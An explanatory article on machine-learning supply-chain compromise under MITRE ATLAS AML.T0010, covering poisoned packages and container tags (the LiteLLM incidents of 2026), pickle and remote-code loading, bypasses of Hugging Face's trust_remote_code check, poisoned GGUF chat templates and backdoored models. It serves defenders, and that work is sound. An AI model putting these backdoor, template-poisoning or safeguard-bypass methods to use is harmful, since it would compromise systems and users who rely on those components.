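# Machine-learning supply-chain compromise (MITRE ATLAS AML.T0010): verifying the source and lineage of datasets, models and components, and gating them at staging

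## What machine-learning supply-chain compromise is

Machine-learning supply-chain compromise is an attack on an AI system through a component that its builders got from someone else. Most teams download a trained model, a dataset and many software packages, adapt the model to their own purpose and run the result on hardware they did not design. An attacker who alters one of these components at its source does not need to break into the systems of the teams that use it, because they obtain the altered version themselves. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, lists the technique as AML.T0010 in *ATLAS* (2026), its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

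*Sentry* (2025), a paper on authenticating models and datasets, describes the machine-learning supply chain as running from collecting and preparing data, through training and evaluation, to deploying the finished service. Artifacts are the files or bundles that a pipeline takes in or produces along the way, such as datasets, models, packages and container images. Ordinary software has had supply-chain problems for years, and *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) argues that openly published models now have them too. An attacker can replace a model with malware, and a publisher can train one on poisoned data (data that someone has altered to make the model misbehave) or with a vulnerable version of a framework. Attackers have already exploited some of these weaknesses.

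### One ordinary pipeline

Suppose a company wants a model that sorts its customers' e-mails into complaints, questions and praise. It might go about it like this.

1. *Download a base model.* The team picks a general language model from a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face where anyone can publish and download models and datasets. What arrives is a folder: the weights (the numbers learned in training), a configuration file, a tokenizer that cuts text into pieces, perhaps a template that lays out the prompt. The publisher may well have started from somebody else's model.
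2. *Download a dataset.* The labelled e-mails come from a public collection. Its compilers took the text from many hands, and may have hired an outside service to label it.
3. *Install packages.* Training needs a framework such as PyTorch, and the package manager then fetches whatever the framework depends on, without anyone on the team choosing it. Often the team also starts from a ready-made container image, a bundle of system files and libraries.
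4. *Fine-tune.* The team continues the base model's training on the e-mails. The model, the data and the packages now run together, on chips and drivers from yet another supplier.
5. *Register.* The new model goes into a model registry, an internal store that keeps track of versions.
6. *Stage.* The team tests the registered version before customers depend on it.
7. *Deploy.* Serving software loads the model, usually from another container image. If the company later turns the sorter into an agent that can answer e-mails, it will also connect tools, many of them written and hosted by strangers.

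Registering and staging normally bring in no outside work, but an attacker who can write to the registry can replace a model there. In the slides for their paper, Meiklejohn and colleagues adapt a diagram of threats to open-source software for models, replacing the build with training. Attackers can change the source or a dependency before training, or compromise the training process itself. After training, they can upload a modified model or take over the registry that distributes it.

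*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) mentions production models with dozens of contributing parties. A weakness in one component can spread to many other projects. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, tracked 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security company's database had flagged as dangerous. One is a sentiment classifier, much like what the e-mail company would be looking for, flagged because its file format allows code to run on loading. It has more than 655,000 downloads, and its name appears in 449 code repositories. Another 24 models descend from it by fine-tuning, 82 public applications on Hugging Face use it, and five repositories ship container images with the model inside. The flag does not mean that anybody planted an attack, but the model's wide use gives an idea of how far one would spread.

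### The ATLAS entry

MITRE defines AI Supply Chain Compromise as gaining initial access "by compromising the unique portions of the AI supply chain". The entry also covers ordinary package dependencies, so it is slightly broader than "unique" suggests. MITRE used to call it "ML Supply Chain Compromise", and older guidance still uses that name.

Initial access is the attacker's first foothold, which may do no harm by itself. Somebody usually has to load the model, import the package or invoke the tool, and MITRE treats that as a separate technique, User Execution (AML.T0011). MITRE adds that the attacker sometimes needs secondary access to complete the attack. For example, a model with a backdoor has hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, so someone still has to give it an input containing that trigger.

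The latest ATLAS release, from July 2026, divides the technique into six sub-techniques and gives each a maturity rating. Roughly, Feasible means researchers have shown the attack can work, Demonstrated means a red team or researchers have carried it out against a realistic system, and Realized means attackers have used it in real attacks.

| Sub-technique | Maturity | What the attacker alters | Where it enters the example |
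|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware (.000) | Feasible | Chips and devices that run the model | Fine-tuning and serving |
| AI Software (.001) | Realized | Frameworks, tools, their dependencies, configuration files, example notebooks | Installing packages |
| Data (.002) | Realized | Public datasets, or the labels from an outside service | Downloading the dataset |
| Model (.003) | Realized | A published model that others build on | Downloading the base model |
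| Container Registry (.004) | Demonstrated | An image, overwritten under its existing name or tag | Installing packages, deploying |
| AI Agent Tool (.005) | Realized | A tool's definition, its code or its responses | Connecting tools |

MITRE added container registries to the list in April 2024 and agent tools in March 2026, reflecting changes in how people build these systems. The ratings record what has happened and are a poor guide to exposure. Container registries are rated only Demonstrated, yet Trend Micro, a security company, found more than 8,000 of them exposed to the internet, and 70% of those let outsiders write to them.

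Hardware is the least detailed of the six sub-techniques. MITRE's two-sentence description says that adversaries may manipulate the hardware supply chain and that AI models often run on specialised hardware such as GPUs and TPUs (chips built for, or well suited to, the arithmetic of neural networks). A chip or accelerator card could reach its buyer with altered circuits or firmware, the low-level software stored on the device. Defenders have little guidance, because MITRE's *Hardware* page in D3FEND, a companion catalogue of defences, has no artifacts attached to the technique yet, and countermeasures are linked through those artifacts.

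An altered chip would also undermine the checks on everything else. The program that scans a model file runs on a processor, so if an attacker controls the processor, a clean result means very little. File checks can't fix this, so the remaining defences are the ones careful server buyers already use. They buy from known suppliers, insist on signed drivers and firmware, and turn on verified boot, in which each stage of start-up checks the next before running it. Since ATLAS rates the attack no higher than Feasible, most organisations can reasonably focus on files first.

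Eight of the catalogue's mitigations bear most directly on the other components.

| Mitigation | What it asks for | Link to AML.T0010 |
|---|---|---|
| M0007 Sanitize Training Data | Find and remove poisoned data before training | Data |
| M0008 Validate AI Model | Test for backdoor triggers, data leakage and adversarial influence | Model |
| M0011 Restrict Library Loading | Stop model files and programs from loading untrusted libraries | None; linked to User Execution |
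| M0013 Code Signing | Enforce signature checks on software and models | AI Software, Model |
| M0014 Verify AI Artifacts | Verify the checksum of every artifact | Whole technique, and Data |
| M0016 Vulnerability Scanning | Scan model files and dependencies for unsafe calls and known flaws | None; linked to User Execution |
| M0023 AI Bill of Materials | List every artifact and resource used to build the system | Whole technique |
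| M0025 Maintain AI Dataset Provenance | Record each dataset's source and every change to it | Data |

In the right-hand column, MITRE links scanning and library restrictions to User Execution because they keep a bad artifact from running, however it arrived. None of the eight mitigations is linked specifically to hardware, container registries or agent tools, so only the two that apply to the whole technique cover those.

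All eight are checks to run or records to keep. They mostly don't specify who runs the check on a given download or what happens to an artifact that fails. A gate settles both questions, because it is an automatic check at a fixed point in the pipeline that allows an artifact through, blocks it, or quarantines it so that nothing can use it until evidence or a person clears it. ATLAS has no mitigation by that name, though Code Signing comes close because it calls for enforcement. A gate is better seen as a way to make the catalogue's checks happen. MITRE's newest advice on red teams, added in July 2026, more or less presupposes a gate, since it recommends that testers send a controlled untrusted model through the normal acquisition path to see whether scanning, signing, approval and isolation hold up.

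Some evidence suggests that enforcement is the missing step. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that NVIDIA signs the models in its public catalogue, but that enforcement where a serving system downloads them "remains manual". Nguyen and colleagues mined 1,156 Python files that name flagged models for recurring patterns of use, and none of the patterns included provenance verification. Their method finds frequent patterns, so it would miss a check that only a handful of projects make. It would also miss a check that a company runs on its own servers before the model reaches the code. Still, if open-source developers normally checked provenance, some trace of it should have appeared in the patterns.

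### What "staging" means

Staging is the controlled step between receiving or building an artifact and using it in training or production. Among machine-learning teams, the word can mean either a holding area for incoming artifacts, where a downloaded model waits until someone has examined it, or the last stage before production in a model registry, where a version that the team built itself waits for final tests.

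The e-mail company would want a gate in both places. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so a signature on the base model no longer matches the model the company is about to deploy. The company needs some way to link the new file to the results of the checks it ran when the base model came in.

ATLAS has a tactic called AI Attack Staging (AML.TA0001), which covers the attacker's own preparation, such as training a stand-in model to practise on or crafting data to fool the target. Some of this happens offline, where the defender cannot see it. The tactic is separate from the staging step at which defenders gate datasets, models and components.

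### Digest, signature, provenance, lineage

A *digest* is a short cryptographic hash of a file. The common hash function SHA-256 takes an input of any length and returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one byte of a ten-gigabyte model changes the digest completely, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file that matches the digest of a given one. A team can therefore record the digest of the model it tested and check the file against it before each use. It can also pin a dependency, which means fixing it to one exact version or digest to keep out later changes at the source. Both measures depend on a trustworthy reference value. An attacker who controls a web page that hosts both the download and its digest can replace both.

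A *signature* is cryptographic proof that the holder of a key or identity approved a given digest, which is a short hash of the content. The signer produces it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. *Sentry* describes how Sigstore, a widely used framework for signing software, computes the digest and then signs it. A signature protects only the files it covers. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), publishers commonly sign the weights but not the templates and metadata around them, which people keep editing afterwards. The attack in that paper works through these unsigned files, and it fails if the publisher signs the whole bundle and the user verifies all of it when the model runs.

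*Provenance* is the record of who made an artifact, from what, and how. For the e-mail sorter, it would include the base model, the dataset, the package versions, the training code and the machine that ran it. Provenance overlaps with an AI bill of materials (AI BOM), a machine-readable list of the datasets, models and software that went into a system, but an AI BOM need not include how they were used. Provenance can be wrong, by accident or on purpose. An attestation is a signed, machine-readable statement about how an artifact was made or checked. The signature at least links the claim to someone who can be held responsible for it.

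*Lineage* is the chain of sources and transformations from which an artifact descends. Provenance might record that the e-mail sorter came from a certain base model; its lineage also includes that model's own base and the data used to train each model. Nguyen and colleagues reconstructed such chains from the Hugging Face tags that name a model's base. Publishers supply those tags and can falsely name a well-known model as the base. Source-lineage verification tries to establish from evidence that an artifact comes from its claimed source and ancestors. Training data is particularly hard to verify. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* finds no efficient method yet for cryptographically binding statements about the data to the resulting model.

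### Three questions about an artifact

It is easy to let these ideas run together. MITRE does so in the entry for Verify AI Artifacts: the mitigation asks for a checksum, which is a digest, but the note that links it to supply-chain compromise talks about checking signatures, and gives the purpose as keeping out "unsafe" artifacts. That is three different questions:

- Are these the right bytes?
- Did they come from the claimed source?
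- Are they safe?

A matching digest shows that a file has the expected bytes, provided the reference value is correct. A valid signature is strong evidence of the file's source, provided the key belongs to the publisher and nobody has stolen it, but neither check shows whether the file is safe.

The answers can differ for the same model. If a stranger copies a sound model and uploads it under a misleading name, the bytes are right and the model is as safe as the original, but the source is false. If a respected laboratory unknowingly trains on a poisoned dataset and signs the result, a user gets the right bytes from the right source, but the model is unsafe. The second case is harder for a gate to catch because every cryptographic check passes.

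Bytes and source are the easier pair to verify, and verifying them has become easier. *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025), the report of an industry meeting on software supply chains, records that one participant said it was an open problem to verify that a downloaded model comes from its claimed author and that no one has tampered with it. Models now have their own signature format, OpenSSF Model Signing, which NVIDIA uses. Signing largely solves the problem when the publisher signs the model and the user checks the signature.

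A team has to check both an artifact's contents and its behavior to judge whether it is safe, because an artifact can be unsafe without containing malware. MITRE counts a model package as unsafe if a bundled template or configuration file changes the model's answers or an agent's actions, even when the runtime software works as designed and the package exploits no flaw in it.

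## Compromised packages, containers and agent tools

Packages, container images and agent tools are ordinary software, and most attacks on them use methods older than the current wave of AI.

### Look-alike and confused names

The easiest method is typosquatting, which requires no break-in. An attacker registers a package under a plausible misspelling of a popular name, puts malware in it and waits for somebody to mistype. Anyone can claim an unused name on PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, which gets about 700 to 800 new projects a day. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), most malware on the index still arrives in new packages, with either look-alike names or new names that the attacker then promotes.

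Dependency confusion can work even when the user types the package name correctly. Many organisations keep private packages on their own index and configure the installer to search both that index and PyPI. An attacker who learns the name of a private package can register the same name on PyPI with a higher version number, which the installer then chooses by default. In 2021 the security researcher Alex Birsan described using this method to run test code inside Apple, Microsoft and dozens of other companies.

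In December 2022, PyTorch's nightly builds, which are daily test versions, depended on a package called torchtriton that the project hosted on its own index. Somebody uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, and people who installed the nightly build on Linux with the standard installer, pip, between 25 and 30 December got that package instead. It collected system details and private files, including the keys people use to log in to other machines, and sent them to the attacker. Stable releases were not affected. The PyTorch team renamed the dependency and reserved the new name on PyPI. Pinning the digest of the genuine torchtriton package would have blocked the malicious one.

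### A poisoned build tool: LiteLLM in March 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source package that lets a program call more than 100 language-model services through one interface. Many companies run it as a gateway that stores their keys for those services. Park (2026) points out in *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격*, an analysis for the Korean PyTorch community, that one infected server can therefore expose every account behind it. Attackers got malware into the real package twice in 2026.

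A project often publishes to PyPI with an API token, which works like a password. Anyone who has the token can upload a new version, and users' installers fetch it like any other update. These tokens stay valid for a long time, so a thief can use one long after stealing it. In March, attackers stole LiteLLM's token through Trivy, an open-source security scanner that LiteLLM ran while building its software.

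1. On 19 March a group known as TeamPCP released a malicious version of Trivy. The group also redirected 75 of the 76 version tags on Trivy's ready-made GitHub build step, according to Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*.
2. LiteLLM's build pipeline installed the newest Trivy every time it ran. It had no pinned version and checked no digest, as JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim of TeamPCP's ongoing supply chain attack* explains, so it fetched the malicious release automatically.
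3. The scanner ran inside the pipeline, where it could read the pipeline's secrets, and sent the credentials to the attackers.
4. On 24 March the attackers used the stolen PyPI token to upload LiteLLM 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 at 10:52, by the timeline in Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*. They went around LiteLLM's own release process.

LiteLLM checked its dependencies with a tool that was itself an unchecked dependency. The same could happen at a staging gate, because its scanners are also downloaded and usually run with broad permissions.

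The malware in 1.82.8 ran whenever any Python program started, even if nobody imported LiteLLM. This led to its discovery, because a bug made the malware start copies of itself until a researcher's machine crashed, at 11:48 according to Integrity360's timeline. The attackers then tried to suppress the warning by flooding the public discussion with automated comments and, as Boost Security found, closing it from a compromised GitHub account. They also used that account to make 70 of the company's private repositories public.

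LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) estimates that the malicious versions were online for about 40 minutes, Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* gives about three hours, and PyPI gives two hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's figure is the best because PyPI carried out the quarantine and reports both the 79 minutes from upload to the first report and the 72 minutes from that report to the quarantine. The 40-minute figure also fits poorly with the other evidence, because it would mean that PyPI removed the packages before anyone discovered the malware.

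PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the two versions in that window. LiteLLM normally gets 15 to 20 million installs a week, or roughly 1,700 a minute, while the malicious versions averaged around 780 a minute. PyPI infers from this that 40 to 50% of installs were unpinned and took the newest version. That is an estimate from averages, but it suggests that a large share of users had nothing to stop a new upload from reaching their machines. LiteLLM's official Docker image, which pinned its dependencies, was unaffected.

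The number of victims is much less certain. Ofonagoro (2026), in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, reported that the malicious releases may also have exposed hundreds of thousands of build pipelines. The 2,500 figure comes from *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), in which the security company SOCRadar reconstructed potential exposure after the fact. SOCRadar also found that 95% of those organisations were exposed before the malicious LiteLLM packages went online, during a five-day run of credential theft that ended with the packages. Exposure could have begun with the packages at only roughly 125 organisations, so the 2,500 figure is better read as an estimate for the whole campaign.

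That campaign kept going because each theft supplied credentials for the next. On 27 March it reached telnyx, a Python package for telephone services, and the malicious versions were available for three hours and 42 minutes. In May a separate wave of attacks published malicious versions of more than 170 packages on npm, the main JavaScript package index, and of two packages on PyPI, including the official Python client of the French AI company Mistral.

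### An unrevoked key: LiteLLM in October 2026

After the March attack, LiteLLM rebuilt its release process. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff, the project's chief executive and technical chief, set out defences against stolen credentials and altered tags. According to Park, the project then introduced a separate repository for releases, signed container images, Docker Hub tags that nobody can change later, and Trusted Publishing. With Trusted Publishing, PyPI accepts uploads from a named build pipeline using tokens that expire quickly, leaving no long-lived token to steal. These measures addressed the March attack quite well, but in October the attacker took control of the build pipeline.

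*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), LiteLLM's root-cause analysis, traces the attack to a mistake on 27 May. Someone committed a configuration file to a public repository, and the file contained the master key to an internal platform for running AI agents. The team noticed quickly, overwrote the commit and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but never revoked the master key.

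On 10 October the attacker used that key to enter the platform, which held a GitHub token so that its agents could propose code changes. The token should have had narrow permissions, but it belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's whole GitHub organisation and worked without a further two-factor check. With owner-level access to every repository, the attacker ran build jobs designed to collect more secrets, including the tokens of two engineers. Zanki (2026), in *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain Attack*, independently found such jobs, and the date matches Wang's account.

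Next the attacker tried to change the release repository so that it would build from a malicious copy of the source. Nobody approved the change, so the approval rules blocked it, and the attacker then used the owner's token to switch the rules off. A release also normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. The team had relaxed this rule earlier in the week to get bug fixes out faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release, and the attacker had two engineers' tokens. Wang notes that the owner's token could have removed this restriction too, so the relaxed rule probably just made the attack harder to notice.

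The pipeline published version 1.107.0 to PyPI at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October. LiteLLM noticed shortly before 13:00, and the PyPI release was frozen by 13:23. The container images took until 14:20 because the team had to wake the people with access to the Docker registry. Wang's analysis replaces LiteLLM's first updates that day, which gave a different account of how the attacker got the GitHub token. Some early reports still contain that account.

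The security company Wiz put the downloads at about 49,000. Park warns against reading this as a count of infected machines, since mirrors and build-system caches also download packages. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that the attack is believed to have hit tens of thousands of users, a figure probably based on the same count. No organisation had publicly confirmed a breach when Martin wrote, five days after the attack. But Wiz saw the attacker testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload, to find out which AI models the accounts could use.

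| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious versions | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 1.107.0 |
| Way in | Poisoned Trivy in the build pipeline | Exposed key, then the GitHub owner's token |
| How it reached PyPI | Stolen token, outside the release process | LiteLLM's own release pipeline |
| Time on PyPI | 2 h 32 min (PyPI); about 40 min (LiteLLM) | About 1 h 43 min |
| Downloads | More than 119,000 | About 49,000 |
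| Victims | No reliable count; 2,500+ organisations is a reconstruction for the wider campaign | No reliable count |

Both attacks were over within three hours, so even a one-day wait before installing new versions would have avoided them.

### Was the October release signed?

LiteLLM states that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version of its container images. The project signed its images with Cosign, a widely used signing tool, so a user who checked the signature against LiteLLM's public key should have seen it pass. LiteLLM replaced the key on 23 October and in November moved to keyless signing, which ties a signature to the identity of the pipeline instead of a stored key. Keyless signing protects against a stolen key, but it would not have helped in October because the genuine pipeline signed the malicious version.

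The PyPI files probably carried valid attestations, though the evidence is indirect. LiteLLM had adopted Trusted Publishing, and the usual GitHub tool for publishing that way creates attestations by default. PyPI recommends them because they let users notice a release that came from outside the normal workflow. They could have exposed an upload like the one in March, which was made with a stolen token, but an attestation shows which pipeline built a file, not whether the source was harmless.

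Comparing the release with the public source would have shown that something was wrong. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, compared every file in the release's source archive with LiteLLM's public repository. The archive didn't match the code LiteLLM had tagged as version 1.107.0. It matched a commit made nearly two hours later, except for five edited files. A single line added to one of those files pulled the malware into the finished packages.

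The other four edits were harmless and also appeared in LiteLLM's legitimate releases. A gate that required each release to match its source exactly would therefore have blocked the legitimate versions as well as the compromised one, and a team that saw the same alarm at every release would soon ignore it. The check becomes useful once the publisher's releases match their source or someone has listed the expected differences.

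### Overwritten container tags

A container tag such as `latest` can be moved from one image to another. When a server starts, it downloads whichever image the tag points to at that moment. Anyone who can write to the registry can point the tag at a different image, and the next server to restart or join the cluster will run that image without any change to the victim's configuration. This is why the openly writable registries that Trend Micro found are dangerous.

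In October the attacker used LiteLLM's pipeline to point four tags at malicious images, without having to break into a registry. The tags were `v1.107.0`, `latest`, `main-latest` and `main-stable`. Cornelißen (2026) lists the same four in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*. Going by its name, `main-stable` is the tag a cautious user would choose. Park's table shows that the exposure began at 11:47 UTC and lasted until 13:51 on GitHub's registry and 14:20 on Docker Hub. Docker users were exposed for up to 50 minutes longer than people who installed from PyPI.

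LiteLLM's immutable tags on Docker Hub didn't prevent the attack, because 1.107.0 was a new version with no existing image to protect, and tags like `latest` have to move to new releases. A deployment that specified its image by digest would have kept running the old image. Companies using LiteLLM's private enterprise registry were also unaffected. ATLAS's rating of Demonstrated for container registries dates from July, before this attack.

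### Malicious runtime extensions

Software that runs models usually accepts extensions. ONNX Runtime, a common engine for running trained models, can load libraries that add new operations. vLLM, a popular server for language models, loads all installed plugins by default when it starts. These extensions have good uses, such as supporting a new chip or an unusual model design.

An attacker can publish an extension that does its advertised job but also runs malicious code. The victim installs it, perhaps while following a model's instructions, and the server loads it into its own process, where it has the server's permissions. It can then read prompts before they reach the model, change answers before they reach the user, or copy the weights.

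The hostile code is in a different artifact, so the model file is unchanged. Its digest matches, its signature is valid and a scan of the file finds nothing. Testing the model's answers helps only if the tests run with the same extensions as production, and even then an extension that only copies data might pass. A gate has to treat extensions as separate artifacts, and the serving software should load only those on an approved list. vLLM has a setting for this, and ATLAS includes a similar mitigation, restricting library loading.

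The October malware used Python's own extension points. Martin, citing Microsoft's analysis, reports that it ran every time Python started, like the malware in LiteLLM 1.82.8. A model server written in Python would therefore have run it, whatever model it was serving.

### Agent tools and the rug pull

In a rug pull, the attacker publishes a harmless component, waits until people rely on it and then releases a malicious update. The attacker doesn't need a stolen credential or a breach. Any review at the time of adoption correctly finds nothing, because the component is still harmless.

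One MITRE case study involves Postmark, a service that companies use to send e-mail. Postmark had put code on GitHub for an MCP server, a program that gives AI agents access to a tool through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. Someone unconnected with the company published a copy on npm as `postmark-mcp`. The first fifteen versions worked as expected. Version 1.0.16, released in September 2025, added one line that sent a hidden copy of every outgoing e-mail to an address the publisher controlled. The e-mails still reached the right people, so users had little reason to suspect anything.

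Koi Security, which found the change, estimated that it affected about 300 organisations. This figure is a guess, because it assumes that a fifth of roughly 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. The publisher later deleted the package from npm, but that did not protect people who had already installed it.

Tools like this are attractive to attackers because people give agents broad permissions and then stop watching each action. The e-mail company from the earlier example might well have picked `postmark-mcp` for its agent, which would have sent password resets, invoices and customer complaints to a stranger. Pinning version 1.0.15 would have kept the malicious line out. Pinning a package doesn't help when the tool runs on somebody else's server, because the operator can change the code or its responses without the user installing anything.

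### The expected name, from the expected place

The victims in these cases got their software through their usual channels, under the name they expected. Torchtriton and `postmark-mcp` came from impostors, but LiteLLM was the genuine project both times. Datadog Security Labs says the March packages "were not fake or typo-squatted", and in October even the build pipeline and the signature were genuine. A gate that checks only the name and the channel would have let all of them in. The bytes were new in every case, so teams were safe if they stayed on a digest they had already approved, but they needed some other reason to trust an update.

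## Model files that run code, and the scanners that look for it

Some model formats let the publisher include code that runs as soon as somebody loads the file, with all the permissions of the person or server that loads it. People expect a Python package to run code, but a model is mostly a very large collection of numbers, and people often download one as casually as they would a spreadsheet.

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes code-based formats, which store instructions for rebuilding a model, from data-based formats, which describe the model in a fixed layout and rely on the user's software to rebuild it. Data-based formats are safer, but a model usually comes with other files, and those can contain code too.

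### How pickle rebuilds a model

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and PyTorch uses it for models. A pickle file stores the steps for making an object, not the finished object. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes these steps roughly as follows.

1. The framework opens the model file, often a ZIP archive, and finds the pickle data inside.
2. A small interpreter built into Python reads the data one instruction at a time. Many instructions just put numbers or text on a stack, a pile from which later instructions take their inputs.
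3. Other instructions import a Python function by name, call it with inputs from the stack, or change an object that already exists.
4. At the stop instruction, the interpreter returns whatever is on top of the stack, which is the model.

Ordinary models need the third step, for instance to call the PyTorch function that turns stored numbers back into tensors (the arrays that hold the weights). But the format doesn't limit which functions a file can import. An attacker can pick one that runs operating-system commands, and the command runs while the file loads, before the user enters a prompt. The rest of the file can still produce a working model, so nothing looks wrong.

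Pickle is still common, although safer formats have existed for years. Qin and colleagues looked at 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, all with more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found pickle-based models in 929 of them (9.3%), including models from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. A company could refuse every pickle file and still use most popular models, but it would lose some well-known ones.

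### Python code in the repository

When the standard libraries don't support a model's design, its publisher can add Python files to the model's repository and name them in the configuration file. Hugging Face's two main loading libraries, transformers (mostly for language models) and diffusers (for models that generate images, video or audio), can then fetch and run those files. Storing the weights in a safe format doesn't prevent this, because the code is in a separate file.

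The safeguard is a setting called `trust_remote_code`, which is off by default. If a repository asks for custom code, loading stops with an error, and the user is supposed to read the code before turning the setting on. In 2026 researchers disclosed several ways to bypass this safeguard.

| Flaw | Library | How code got past the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-44827 | diffusers | The check and the loader worked out the name of the custom file differently |
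| CVE-2026-45804 | diffusers | The repository changed between the check and the main download |
| CVE-2026-44513 | diffusers | The code came from a second repository or a local folder, which the check did not cover |
| CVE-2026-4372 | transformers | A field in the configuration file made the library download and import code as if it were one of its own components |

*FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) traces the three diffusers entries to a single mistake. The library checked for custom code while downloading the repository, then loaded the code later without checking again. Any route that skipped the download step therefore also skipped the check, according to OSV's public vulnerability record, *CVE-2026-44513*.

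The second flaw depends on timing. Diffusers fetched the configuration file, checked it, and then fetched everything else in a separate request about 0.3 seconds later. An attacker with write access to a popular repository could periodically swap in a malicious configuration and immediately restore the original. For a small share of downloads, the swap would fall between the two requests, though the attacker couldn't time it to hit a chosen victim. Hugging Face fixed all three flaws in diffusers 0.38.0 by moving the check to the point where the code loads.

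The transformers flaw affected only installations with an optional package named kernels, which is common on servers with GPUs. The library copied settings from the model's configuration file onto its internal objects, including private ones that outsiders were not meant to control. Underhill (2026), in *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution*, reports about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions before the patch, though many of those would have lacked the optional package.

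Zaban and Shani also reported a flaw in transformers that affects people who *have* agreed to run a repository's code. Some loading paths fetch the newest version of the code instead of the version that was current when loading began. The library prints a warning but still runs the new code. Pinning the repository to one commit, a fixed snapshot of its files, prevents both this and the 0.3-second problem. It would not have helped with the file-name flaw, because the malicious file could already be in the pinned snapshot.

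Attackers often don't need to exploit a flaw, because users routinely run the scripts supplied with a model. In May 2026 someone copied OpenAI's Privacy Filter release on Hugging Face, with a nearly identical description, and added a loading script that downloaded password-stealing malware onto the computers of Windows users who ran it. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository Open-OSS/privacy-filter* (2026) reports that the repository was among the hub's top trending ones and showed more than 200,000 downloads by the time Hugging Face removed it.

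### GGUF files and chat templates

GGUF is the usual format for running language models on one's own computer with programs such as llama.cpp, LM Studio or Ollama. Loading a GGUF file does not normally run the publisher's code, because the format is data-based. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026), an analysis for the security project Malspark, describes two places where an attacker can still hide something.

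The first is the chat template, a small program in a language called Jinja. A language model reads one long text, so before every reply the software uses the template to assemble the conversation into that form, with markers for who said what. The template can include conditions, such as adding a sentence whenever a certain phrase appears in the user's message. The added text never shows up in the chat window. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* points out that an attacker can use a template to change how a model responds without retraining it, even when the rest of the file is sound.

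A template could also try to break out of Jinja and run commands on the machine. The C++ programs that run GGUF files use a restricted version of Jinja that doesn't run on Python, and transformers renders templates in a sandbox that limits what they can reach. Servers that use plain Jinja lack this protection.

The second hiding place is the end of the file. A GGUF file begins with a header and tables that give the position of every tensor, followed by the weights. Model loaders read only those positions and ignore anything after the last tensor. An attacker can append a program there, and the model will still load and answer as before. The hidden program does nothing until something else extracts and runs it.

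Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* described poisoned GGUF templates in July 2025. It also warned that a repository can display a clean template online, so a reviewer needs to check the template in the downloaded file.

### What safetensors removes and leaves

A safetensors file holds only tensors and a description of them. It contains no instructions to execute, so the pickle attack is impossible. The loader also rejects any file whose tensors don't exactly fill its data section, so an attacker can't hide a program after the last tensor.

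Safetensors covers only the weights file. A safetensors model still needs a chat template, which is normally a separate file in the same repository and is open to the same template attacks. The repository can also require custom Python code or include a harmful script, and the weights can hold hidden behaviour, which no file format prevents. Insisting on safetensors is probably the easiest large improvement a team can make, provided it doesn't treat everything else in the repository as harmless.

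Converting a pickle model to safetensors requires loading the pickle once, and that load needs the same isolation as running any other untrusted program.

### "Safe" settings that failed

Digregorio and colleagues studied how five widely used frameworks save and load models. Two of the options they examined, Keras's "safe mode" and Skops (a library for scikit-learn models), were presented as secure ways to share a complete model. They found six previously unknown flaws in these two options, each of which let a model file run arbitrary code on loading.

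Both options avoid pickle and describe the model in JSON. But the JSON could name Python functions, which the software then looked up and called, much as pickle does.

The first flaw in Keras let a configuration file present an ordinary Python function as a layer of the model. Keras 3.9 limited imports to trusted modules, but the researchers then found that they could get the same result with Keras's own internal functions, including one that switches safe mode off. The third flaw took no skill to exploit, because Keras silently ignored safe mode when a user turned it on and loaded an older HDF5 file. Google's security team declined to fix this, saying that it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary", but the Keras team fixed it in version 3.11.3.

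Skops shows users a list of unfamiliar object types and asks them to approve each one. Two of its flaws let an attacker make the list differ from what Skops ran, so a careful user could approve what looked like a plain integer and run the attacker's code. The diffusers safeguard failed in a similar way, because the library loaded something other than what it had checked.

| Format or setting | What it allows | Remaining problem |
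|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, `weights_only=False` | Any Python object | Runs arbitrary code by design |
| PyTorch, `weights_only=True` | Tensors and simple values | The model's code must come from somewhere else |
| Keras, safe mode on | A complete model, without untrusted embedded functions | Three flaws, since fixed |
| Keras, safe mode off | A complete model with embedded functions | Runs arbitrary code by design |
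| TensorFlow SavedModel | A graph of operations | Developers warn against loading untrusted models |
| scikit-learn with Skops | Types the user approves | Three flaws, and it relies on the user's judgement |
| scikit-learn with ONNX | A limited set of operations | Many models can't be converted |
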